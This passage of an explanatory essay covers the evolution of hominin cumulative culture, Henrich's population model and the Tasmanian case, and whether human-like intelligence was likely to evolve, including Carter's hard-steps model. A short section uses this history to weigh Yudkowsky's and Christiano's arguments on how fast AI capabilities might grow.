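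Even this late date leaves a long delay before farming. Neanderthals made tools with 9 to 13 steps, and Paige found that their tools were not qualitatively different in complexity from those of *Homo sapiens* at the time. If both species inherited cumulative culture from a common ancestor, hominins had it for more than half a million years before anyone farmed.

### Planning a tool and carrying it

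Knocking a flake off a cobble takes good aim but little planning, because the flake is useful at once. Making a handaxe takes longer, and some blows only prepare the stone for later ones. Dietrich Stout, who studies how people learn to make such tools, said in an Emory University statement (2021) that makers have to control how the edge breaks, partly by preparing the surface they are about to strike. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) describes flaking as a hierarchy of goals and smaller actions that serve them, with four levels in Oldowan flaking and six in late handaxe-making.

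A practised toolmaker could carry out much of this sequence from habit. But stones differ and often break in unexpected ways, so a completely fixed sequence would fail much of the time. Handaxes are therefore reasonable evidence that their makers planned a few minutes ahead to make a tool they may already have wanted.

Carrying tools is better evidence of foresight, because people who carry a handaxe for hours may be preparing for a future need. According to a review in Undark, Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley argue in *The Invention of Tomorrow* that *Homo erectus* needed more foresight to make handaxes than any other animal could manage. They add that hominins seem to have carried handaxes over great distances and used them more than once.

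The distance a stone was carried does not by itself show how far ahead anyone was thinking. Different people could have moved it 20 kilometres in many short trips. Hominins may also have kept handaxes because they had learned to value them, which is how Lind explained tool saving in ravens and apes. Repeated use of the same handaxe is consistent with both foresight and this simpler explanation.

*The acheulean handaxe* defends a more radical possibility, that the tendency to make handaxes was partly genetic, as song is in many birds. This would help explain why the tools changed so little. If handaxe-making was fully cultural, it is harder to explain why later cultural traditions changed so much faster. A common answer is that brains improved, for example through better working memory. But signs of modern behaviour appeared at several African sites between about 90,000 and 70,000 years ago,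 disappeared, and later returned. A lasting genetic improvement would not readily explain the disappearance.

### Knowledge that no one person has to invent

Skills can also come and go because of changes in how people learn from each other. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* argues that many people of modest ability, inventing and selecting ideas over generations, can quickly produce better solutions than any single genius. For example, people make bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, edible by soaking and toasting it for a long time. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still cause serious illness over the years, so someone who judged the process by taste might stop too early. Copying the whole recipe is safer, even without understanding it.

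People can build on earlier inventions only if they copy them accurately enough, and teaching helps them do so. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, assessed what kind of learning would have been needed to pass on each of 103 practices from the Palaeolithic (the period of stone tools before farming). They conclude that hominins could explain things openly to each other by at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps with gestures and words, and that the period between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. These conclusions depend on archaeologists' judgements about how hard each practice was to learn. Fixing a stone point to a wooden shaft plausibly required teaching. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* notes that this is extremely difficult to learn just by watching,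 especially when it involves glue.

Contact between groups gives each group more techniques to combine. Suppose two groups each know ten techniques, none of them in common. Each group can form 45 pairs. If they meet and share everything, they can form 190 pairs, 100 of which neither group could have tried before. Most combinations will be useless, but a few may lead to a new tool. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models this process and finds that migration between groups can produce innovations that neither would have made alone. In the model, a larger repertoire can also support a larger population, which sustains an even larger repertoire.

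### A model of lost skills

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses a simple model to show how the number of learners can determine whether a skill improves or disappears. In each generation, N people try to copy the most skilled member of the previous one. Most do worse, but a few do better through luck or experiment. In the model, α is how far the most likely result falls below the skill of the person they copy, and β is how widely the results spread.

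The results follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail, so exceptionally good copies are more common than they would be in a bell curve. In this distribution, the best of N people exceeds the average by about β ln N. The average learner falls short of that best person by α − 0.577β, where 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is therefore

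$$\Delta\bar z = \beta\ln N-(\alpha-0.577\beta)=-\alpha+\beta(0.577+\ln N)$$

Skill improves when the advantage of having a better person to copy outweighs the loss from imperfect copying. This happens when N exceeds

$$N^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-0.577}$$

A skill needs about 616 learners to survive if α is seven times β, and about 4,550 if α is nine times β. Suppose a population falls from 5,000 learners to 800. The easier skill keeps improving, though more slowly, while the harder one starts to decline. This happens without anyone becoming less intelligent, because the best toolmaker among 800 people is usually not as good as the best among 5,000, so the next generation has a worse example to copy.

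N counts everyone who learns from the same pool of experts, which can include members of several bands. A small group that regularly meets its neighbours can therefore keep a skill that it would lose in isolation. Better teaching has the same effect because it lowers α, which reduces the number of learners needed.

In this version of the model, skill either rises or falls forever. Mesoudi's *Model 9*, a simulation written for teaching, suggests making skills harder to copy as they become more advanced. If the difficulty of copying (α) grows in proportion to average skill, skill stops rising once copying losses cancel the gains. Going from 800 learners to 8,000 would then raise this limit by only about a third, whereas halving the difficulty of copying would double it. On these assumptions, population growth alone is unlikely to explain why modern technology has expanded so much. Teaching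 and writing, which help people copy more accurately, could make a larger difference.

### The Tasmanian case and its critics

Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds of others, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers. Early Tasmanians had made bone tools for thousands of years, but the tools became rarer after 8,000 years ago and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from the archaeological record around the same time.

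Henrich estimates that about 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Excluding children, older people and whichever sex did not practise a particular skill leaves about 800 learners. With that many learners, his model predicts that simple skills would survive or improve while difficult ones declined. Tasmanian stone tools did improve slightly as bone tools disappeared.

Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up certain tools because they no longer needed them. Henrich replies by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. The Fuegians lived in a similar but colder place and also hunted seals, yet they used nets, harpoons and sewn clothing. Their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice as many people as Tasmania, and they exchanged ideas with larger populations to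 the north.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both the model and Henrich's account of Tasmania. It argues that bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians later made more difficult things, such as woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters. If Tasmanians lost skills because the skills were too hard to copy, bone points should have outlasted canoes. Henrich also mentions a proposal that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished.

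Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that learners usually copy the best person available. In many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and simulations in which they learn only from parents produce no link between population size and skill. Henrich had already considered a mixture of learning from parents and copying the best person, and found that it slowed change without altering the number of learners needed. Estimates of how much people learn from their parents range from about 5% to 80%, so it is unclear which assumption is closer to ancient life. Vaesen and colleagues add that people can make up for the loss of a good teacher by practising more.

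Comparisons between societies give the population explanation mixed support. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) examined 40 groups of farmers and herders, and the other study examined fishing and farming communities in the Pacific. Four of the remaining six found that only environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food, predicted tool complexity.

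*Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, risk predicts complex tools better than population density does. The evidence for a population effect is strongest in farming societies, but everyone was a hunter-gatherer until about 12,000 years ago, so there were no farming societies during the long delay that Henrich's model might help explain. However, the studies compare living or recently recorded groups, many of which trade with neighbours, so census figures may be a poor measure of how many people they learn from.

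### Culture that accumulates and culture without a ceiling

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that accumulation can't be what makes human culture special, because other animals' cultures accumulate too. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time. Chimpanzees have used tools for thousands of years, perhaps millions. Morgan and Feldman also compare culture with other ways parents influence their young, such as chemical changes that affect which genes are active, and conclude that accurate transmission is not unique to humans either.

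They then consider seven other possible differences, including the ability to pass on acquired traits and the ability to generate new ideas deliberately, and settle on the range of things human culture can change. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* explains that animal cultures affect only a few activities, such as feeding and courtship, while human cultures affect a constantly growing number. Animals may improve a migration route over many generations, but the improvements end once the route is as direct as the terrain allows. A person who improves a route might also invent a boat, and then a way to navigate at night.

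Colagè and d'Errico similarly distinguish between getting better at exploiting one natural phenomenon and learning to exploit new ones. Finding a better way to fracture stone is an example of the first, while starting to use fire to harden glue, or later to smelt metal, is an example of the second. Technology could not have expanded without the second kind of change, because broken stone has limited uses.

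Morgan and Feldman offer a hypothesis about the mental abilities behind open-endedness, but we can't tell from the stone tools when those abilities evolved. Someone who watched hominins make handaxes for a million years would probably have concluded that their technology had reached its limit. Their minds may have held it back, or they may have had suitable minds but too few people, poor teaching or little contact between groups. Social learning may be an important part of the explanation. In the tests that found no general factor in chimpanzees or young children, the children did better than the chimpanzees only at learning from others.

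### Why farming waited for the end of the ice age

Farming is better evidence that people had the abilities it requires long before they began to farm. It began separately in several places, including the Near East, China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea, within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. The ancestors of these farmers had mostly lived apart for tens of thousands of years. These populations are unlikely to have each evolved the intelligence to farm at nearly the same time. More probably, their shared ancestors already had it, and conditions later changed everywhere.

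Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming became possible because the climate changed. The last ice age was dry, and its temperatures and rainfall could change sharply within decades. The air also contained about a third less carbon dioxide than in the warm period that followed, so many plants grew more slowly. People who depended on a few crops would have risked starvation whenever the weather changed, while hunter-gatherers could move or switch to other foods. Farmers would also have struggled to improve a plant over many generations if the best variety kept changing.

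A good climate can't have been enough to start farming, although the climate explanation fits the timing well. The world was also warm between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already existed, but archaeologists have found no sign of farming from that time. People may have lacked knowledge that later generations had built up, such as how to process and store wild grain, or there may have been too few of them to need more food from the same land. Their minds may also have differed in some way that skeletons don't show.

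Once people farmed, population and technology could increase each other. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, describe how larger populations have more inventors and are less likely to lose inventions by chance, while better technology allows populations to grow further. Hunter-gatherers could benefit from the same feedback, but better hunting leaves fewer animals to hunt. Farmers can increase their food supply by clearing more land and planting better crops. Technology could therefore expand rapidly without any change in individual intelligence.

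### Selection for cognition and selection for technology

Two writers on AI have disagreed about what this history implies. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky took the growth of hominin brains as evidence that better cognition kept bringing worthwhile returns, without each further improvement requiring much more selection. He argued from this that a self-improving AI might also keep getting large returns. In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that evolution had scarcely selected apes for the ability to make technology, so humans could overtake chimpanzees quickly once selection began to favour that ability. He concluded that the human case gives little reason to expect a similar jump in AI, because developers try to make AI useful at every stage.

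The stone tools support Christiano's distinction between selection for cognition and selection for technology. Between about 1.6 million and 600,000 years ago, hominin brains grew by roughly half, but the number of steps needed to make their tools hardly changed. In the past 12,000 years, technology has expanded enormously while average brain size has fallen. This pattern does not refute Yudkowsky's claim about returns to cognition, because larger brains may have helped hominins find food, manage alliances or raise children without leaving evidence in their stone tools. But it makes brain growth a poor guide to how fast technology should improve.

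Selection may also have favoured invention only weakly, even when inventions were very useful. Fitness is relative, so a hominin who invents a better spear gains an advantage only until the neighbours copy it. After that everyone hunts better, and the inventor's genes spread no faster than anyone else's. A talent for copying would often have been just as useful, and less risky, as long as someone else in the group experimented.

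## How repeatable was the evolution of human-like intelligence?

Only the human lineage has developed technology that keeps expanding with no evident limit. Biologists and astronomers have argued for decades about whether that makes human-like intelligence a fluke. Much of the argument has been about life on other planets, because a search for alien radio signals is likely to succeed only if intelligence evolves fairly often.

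### Humans and their functional equivalents

In 1964 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued against that bet in "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids". Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, summarises the reasoning: no extinct species has ever evolved a second time, so we shouldn't expect anything like humans to appear elsewhere. Gould later illustrated his own version of this view by comparing life's history to a tape rewound and played again.

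The astronomer Carl Sagan thought Simpson's point was true but irrelevant. In a 1995 exchange with the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, Sagan said that astronomers were looking for the "functional equivalent" of humans, meaning any creature able to build and operate a radio telescope. Many evolutionary paths might lead to such a creature, and their chances add up. If there were a thousand independent paths, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance on a given planet, about one planet in ten would have radio telescopes. Sagan also thought that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid, and that fossils show an overall trend towards intelligence.

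Mayr replied that bacteria, single-celled protists, fungi and plants had never become intelligent. Of more than 28 animal phyla (the broadest groups of animals), only the one that includes vertebrates had done so, with octopuses and their relatives a doubtful second. Among the thousands of subdivisions within our phylum, high intelligence had evolved only in one small branch of the primates. Sagan objected that bacteria and protists are our ancestors, so they did evolve intelligence. Lineweaver sides with Mayr because the lineages of today's bacteria have evolved separately from ours for about 3 billion years and have remained bacteria.

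Neither calculation gives a usable probability. Mayr's count treats every group as a separate trial, but related species share most of their history, and plants have no muscles for a brain to control. Sagan's sum depends on how many paths lead to intelligence and how likely each one is, and nobody knows either.

The fossil trend is weaker evidence than Sagan thought. Lineweaver points out that if we pick a trait in which our species is extreme and trace it back through our ancestors, we are bound to find that it increased. Tracing nose length through the elephant's ancestors would likewise show a steady rise to the modern trunk, although most of the elephant's relatives have kept short noses. As the fossil evidence on mammals showed, relative brain size has risen consistently in only a few groups.

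### What has evolved more than once

Conway Morris avoids this problem by arguing from convergence, which doesn't depend on following one lineage. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Sabre-toothed predators evolved among both placental cats and marsupials. A trait that evolves repeatedly in separate lineages is unlikely to require a rare accident.

The lower abilities on the ladder pass this test easily, since anticipatory responses and learning are widespread. Planning is less common but also seems to have evolved several times, even in animals with tiny brains. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. From the top of a tower, each spider could see two displays, one with lures made from prey spiders and one with pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each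 display, and the apparatus was surrounded by shallow water, which *Portia* avoids. To reach the correct walkway, the spider had to climb down and walk directly away from the prey. The experimenters removed the lures once it had left the tower, so it couldn't steer by sight.

Each spider had one trial and no training, yet 251 took the correct walkway and only 15 took the wrong one. An animal whose brain would fit on a pinhead can therefore choose a route before setting out. However, the spiders were hungry for food they could see, so the test shows planning but not foresight. *Portia*'s skill may also be largely specialised for hunting.

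Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, collect similar evidence from larger animals to assess the argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. Their examples include a crow called Betty, which bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools and have some sense of number, and one review rates them as comparable to great apes. Octopuses also use tools, and have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles.

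| Animals | Last ancestor shared with humans (years ago) | What that ancestor had |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | about 85 million | a small mammalian brain |
| Elephants | about 100 million | a small mammalian brain |
| Crows and ravens | 300–325 million | a simpler vertebrate brain |
| Octopuses | at least 560 million | a very primitive nervous system |

None of these animals has started a technological expansion. Lineweaver notes that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope. Dolphins are handicapped by their lack of hands, but octopuses have eight arms and crows can make tools with their beaks. So convergence supports Conway Morris's view on flexible problem-solving, and perhaps on some planning, but it provides no example of the further change that happened in humans.

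### What counts as independent

Lineweaver also doubts that the existing examples are as independent as they look. Animals that evolved eyes separately shared about 3.5 billion years of ancestry before their lineages split perhaps 500 million years ago. They inherited the same light-sensitive proteins and many of the same genes for building heads. Dolphins and humans likewise started with the same kind of small brain and the same genetic "toggle switches" for enlarging it. Lineages that share this much may evolve similar traits even if no others would.

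This is a serious objection to inferring what would evolve on another planet, where life would not have inherited those tools. It has less force against predictions about what would happen on Earth after vertebrates, or even nervous systems, had evolved. The number of shared years is also a poor guide to the evolution of brains in particular. Octopuses and humans share most of their evolutionary history, but their brains evolved almost entirely after their lineages separated.

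Birds and mammals share much more. Their fish ancestors, according to Osvath and Johansson, already had an early hippocampus, which held a map of their surroundings, and a cerebellum, which helped them distinguish their own movements from changes in the world. After the two lineages separated, mammals evolved the neocortex, while birds evolved equivalent functions in other forebrain tissue. Mammals also evolved the prefrontal cortex and birds the nidopallium caudolaterale, which both integrate information and help control behaviour. Crocodilians have a small area like the one in birds, so the bird version may have begun to evolve before birds did.

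If ravens and apes both plan, they probably use a map inherited from their common ancestor, but the brain tissue they use it with evolved separately. Planning could then be likely to evolve in warm-blooded vertebrates but very unlikely to evolve in a lineage that started without such a map.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, question whether the animals have converged on the same abilities. We can compare wings because we can see what they do, but "intelligence" and "executive control" are concepts from human psychology, and researchers infer them in other animals from behaviour that different processes might produce. Barton and Barrett also note that people ask whether crows are like apes, but never the reverse.

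They also argue that thinking can't be separated from sensing and moving. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and an amputated arm keeps exploring. Human infants who fail a standard test of memory for an object's location can pass it if someone puts weights on their arms or stands them up. Neither change should matter if the test measures only a mental representation of the object.

If Barton and Barrett are right, flexible behaviour has still evolved many times, but there may be no common path towards human intelligence, which makes it much harder to say that an octopus has gone part of the way. But they may overstate the difficulty. If an animal applies a solution learned in one setting to problems that need different senses and movements, some of its ability must be less tied to its body than they suggest.

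### The observer problem

Everyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. They would find that every necessary step had occurred in their planet's past whether intelligence evolves on half of all planets with life or on one in a billion, as long as there are enough planets for it to evolve somewhere. We therefore can't use our own case to distinguish between these possibilities. The same applies to each step that intelligence required, such as the origin of complex cells or of the first neurons.

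Shulman and Bostrom explain that this problem doesn't affect evidence from traits our ancestors didn't need. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours. We would exist whether or not bats had evolved echolocation, so finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. The intelligence of octopuses and crows is evidence of the same kind.

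These cases are evidence against a very improbable step between the first simple nervous systems and brains like those of crows and elephants. They don't rule out extraordinary luck before that, since the wormlike ancestor of octopuses and humans may have had a nervous system with some rare feature that made later brains possible. They also don't rule out that the last stage, from intelligence like that of crows and elephants to human intelligence, is very hard. In a set of slides, Shulman lists these two possibilities and a third, that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily.

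The first technological species may prevent others from evolving, so the absence of a second one today may not be evidence that the last stage was hard. Humans have driven many animals to extinction, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that all other hominins are extinct. This can explain why there is no other technological species now, but not why none evolved before us.

All this assumes that our own existence is no evidence about the odds, which some philosophers dispute. Under the self-indication assumption, if someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people for heads or a thousand for tails, anyone who finds that they exist should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. By the same reasoning, we should strongly favour theories in which intelligence evolves often. But one awkward consequence of the principle is that anyone who gives even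 a tiny probability to an infinite universe full of observers like us would have to become certain of it.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes Whitmire's related objection about the origin of life. The usual argument gives life on Earth a probability of 1, whether or not life starts easily, because we already know it exists. Whitmire replies that we should ask how probable it was before it happened, as scientists do when they test a new theory against old data. Life on Earth would then be evidence that life starts easily. But a reporter who interviews only lottery winners can't learn the odds of winning from meeting one, and the dispute is over whether we are in the same position.

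### Hard steps and the time left over

Another clue is that intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet unfit for complex life in about another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter found it suspicious that processes as different as evolution and the burning of stars had such similar timescales.

Carter considered three possibilities. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than a star ages, we should have appeared much earlier. If the two processes usually take about the same time, that would be a coincidence. If intelligence usually takes far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce it, and the few that do must produce it within their star's lifetime. Carter chose the third explanation.

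*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses radioactive half-lives to defend the assumption that unrelated timescales rarely coincide. Only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive isotopes have half-lives between a tenth of a year and ten years, so a half-life picked at random is unlikely to be close to a year. The comparison applies to evolution only if the time evolution needs could also fall almost anywhere in a huge range and nothing about the planet links that time to the time available.

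Carter's model supposes that intelligence requires n "hard" steps in a fixed order. A hard step is so improbable that its expected waiting time is longer than the time T for which the planet stays habitable. If step i has a constant chance λᵢ per year, the chance that it has happened by time t is roughly λᵢt. The chance that all n steps have happened by then, in the right order, is

$$P(t)\approx\frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n\,t^n}{n!}$$

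The n! is there because only one of the n! possible orders will do. Now consider only the planets that succeed before T. The share of them that have finished by time t is

$$\frac{P(t)}{P(T)}=\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

The λs have cancelled. The average finishing time on these planets, and the time left afterwards, are therefore

$$\bar t=\int_0^T t\,\frac{n\,t^{n-1}}{T^n}\,dt=\frac{n}{n+1}\,T,\qquad T-\bar t=\frac{T}{n+1}$$

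Dropping points at random onto a line gives the same result. Five points divide the line into six gaps of equal average length, and the last gap represents the time left. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and there were five hard steps, the expected time left is 5.5/6, or about 0.9 billion years, which is close to the estimate for Earth.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because other numbers of steps fit too:

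| Hard steps | Expected time left (billion years) | Chance of at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 33% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1% |

The timing of our evolution counts against dozens of hard steps but can't distinguish two from seven. Carter originally proposed one or two, when astronomers expected Earth to stay habitable for another 5 billion years. After climate studies cut that estimate to about 1 billion years, he raised the number to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007). The six candidates were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sex, large animals and human civilisation.

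Carter says these steps are spaced as the model predicts, with gaps of roughly 0.6 to 1.3 billion years. But the model predicts equal gaps only on average. With five steps in 5.5 billion years, individual gaps would have a standard deviation of almost 0.8 billion years, so most histories would be less regular than ours appears to be. Carter also assigned two steps to each of the longest geological eons partly because even spacing seemed to require it, so the spacing is not an independent test of the model.

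The time each step took doesn't show how hard it was. Shulman and Bostrom quote an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson. People have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Some locks would normally take minutes and others 10 or 100 hours. Among the few people who open all five in time, the hardest locks all seem to have taken about the same time. For them, even a lock that normally takes a million years would have opened, on average, in a fraction of an hour.

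The model is more informative about recent evolution. If the last of five hard steps has just happened, the other four could have occurred at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is only about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that there was probably at most one hard step in that period. The chance that another of the five steps occurred since our last shared ancestor with octopuses is about 41%, so timing alone doesn't suggest that complex brains evolve easily.

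### How much depends on the starting assumptions

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) chose up to four transitions and estimated how hard each was, rather than assuming that steps were hard and estimating how many there were. The transitions were the origins of life, complex cells, sex, and intelligence with language.

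A version with one transition shows how their method works. Suppose that the transition takes β billion years on average and happened after t billion years. The probability of that timing, given that someone is there to observe it, is proportional to

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,e^{-t/\beta}}{1-e^{-T/\beta}}$$

The denominator is the chance that the transition happens in time. With t = 4.5 and T = 5.5, the formula gives 0.0002 if β is half a billion years, 0.12 if it is 5 billion, and 0.18 if it is a trillion or even a quadrillion. The late date is therefore good evidence against a fast transition, but it can't distinguish a slow one from an almost impossible one.

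The rest depends on what we believed beforehand. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave equal weight to every order of magnitude for β, from about the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10 billion billion years. The timing makes short waits unlikely, and most of the remaining range consists of waits far longer than Earth will last. With all four transitions included, they put the probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence at 0.03%, down from 18% before they considered the timing. They gave an 89% probability to a chance below one in 10²⁴, roughly the number of stars in the observable universe.

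Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far they would have to lower the maximum average wait for a transition to change this result. With a limit of about 16 billion years, there would be a 10% probability that Earth-like planets have a better than one-in-ten chance of success. A limit of about 4 billion years would raise that probability to 50%. The researchers think such limits are unreasonably strict, because a transition might require a rare combination of changes that are useless on their own, and each extra change with two possible states would double the number of combinations.

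That is plausible for the origin of life, which had to begin without natural selection, but less convincing for intelligence. Hominin brains seem to have grown gradually within species, and tools became more complex over hundreds of thousands of years. This looks more like a series of useful improvements than one lucky combination. Language could be an exception, since some linguists think it appeared suddenly.

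Evidence that a transition happened twice would change the result much more than a more accurate date for it would. Multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be astronomically improbable. But even finding complex cells 3 billion years old, more than a billion years older than the accepted evidence, would not rule out an expected wait for them of more than a trillion years.

### When Earth became ready

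Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there are several geological reasons why intelligence might have been delayed, especially a lack of oxygen. Carter had found it hard to think of any reason. The early atmosphere had almost no oxygen. Complex cells probably needed a little, which became available only after oxygen began to build up about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Judging by the highest settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's level to live permanently. The atmosphere has stayed above that only for the past 400 million years or so, about 9% of Earth's history. An open fire needs even more, about 88%.

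On this account, each stage of life could begin only when conditions on Earth allowed it, and may then have followed without extraordinary luck. Humans appeared late because they couldn't have breathed the air for most of Earth's history.

Oxygen removes much of Carter's coincidence. If the planet became suitable for people 400 million years ago and stays so for another billion years, we appeared 29% of the way through the available time. Carter's formula gives a 29% chance of appearing that early if one hard step remained when that period began, 8% if two remained and 2% if three remained. The timing is evidence against several hard steps in the evolution of land animals into people, but one hard step would not be surprising.

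Carter considered oxygen in 2007 and calculated that treating it as an outside constraint would bring the number of hard steps back to one or two. But he preferred to treat the rise of oxygen as a result of life's evolution, and so perhaps of a hard step. Mills and colleagues agree that living things produced the oxygen, but argue that once bacteria could release it by photosynthesis, it would probably build up eventually. So the two sides disagree about whether that kind of photosynthesis, which seems to have evolved only once, was improbable.

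Mills and colleagues argue that something that looks unique may not have been improbable, partly because other examples may have died out without trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the structures used for photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, in the ancestors of algae and plants. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed.

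The first lineage to evolve a trait may also prevent others from evolving it by using up the space or resources they would need. Early oxygen-producing bacteria could have outcompeted any rivals before those rivals became efficient. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among hominins before our species displaced the others. But Neanderthals were so closely related to us that they are weak evidence about whether such intelligence would evolve in a distant lineage.

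These explanations show that a trait with a single origin wasn't necessarily unlikely to evolve, but not that it was likely, and Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the hard-steps model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tested a version in which vertebrates couldn't move onto land until oxygen was high enough, and intelligence couldn't evolve until they had. This made faster rates more likely, but there was still a probability of over 60% that the odds were below one in a trillion. That figure again depends on allowing for extremely long waits.

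Papers from 2026 have not resolved the disagreement. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) follows Carter in treating life's early start as a possible selection effect. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes both Carter's hard-steps model and the alternative without hard steps.

Astronomers may be able to test some of these ideas. If Mills and colleagues are right, many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen-rich atmospheres, and signs of technology should be common on the older ones. If the origin of life was a hard step, signs of any life should be rare.

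Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes planets around red dwarfs much less suitable for complex life. Red dwarfs are small stars that last about 100 times as long as the Sun. In Carter's model, the chance of completing n hard steps in time T grows as Tⁿ, so 100 times as long would make two steps 10,000 times as likely and four steps 100 million times as likely. If planets around red dwarfs were as habitable as Earth, nearly all intelligent life should be there, and it would be odd that we orbit a star like the Sun.
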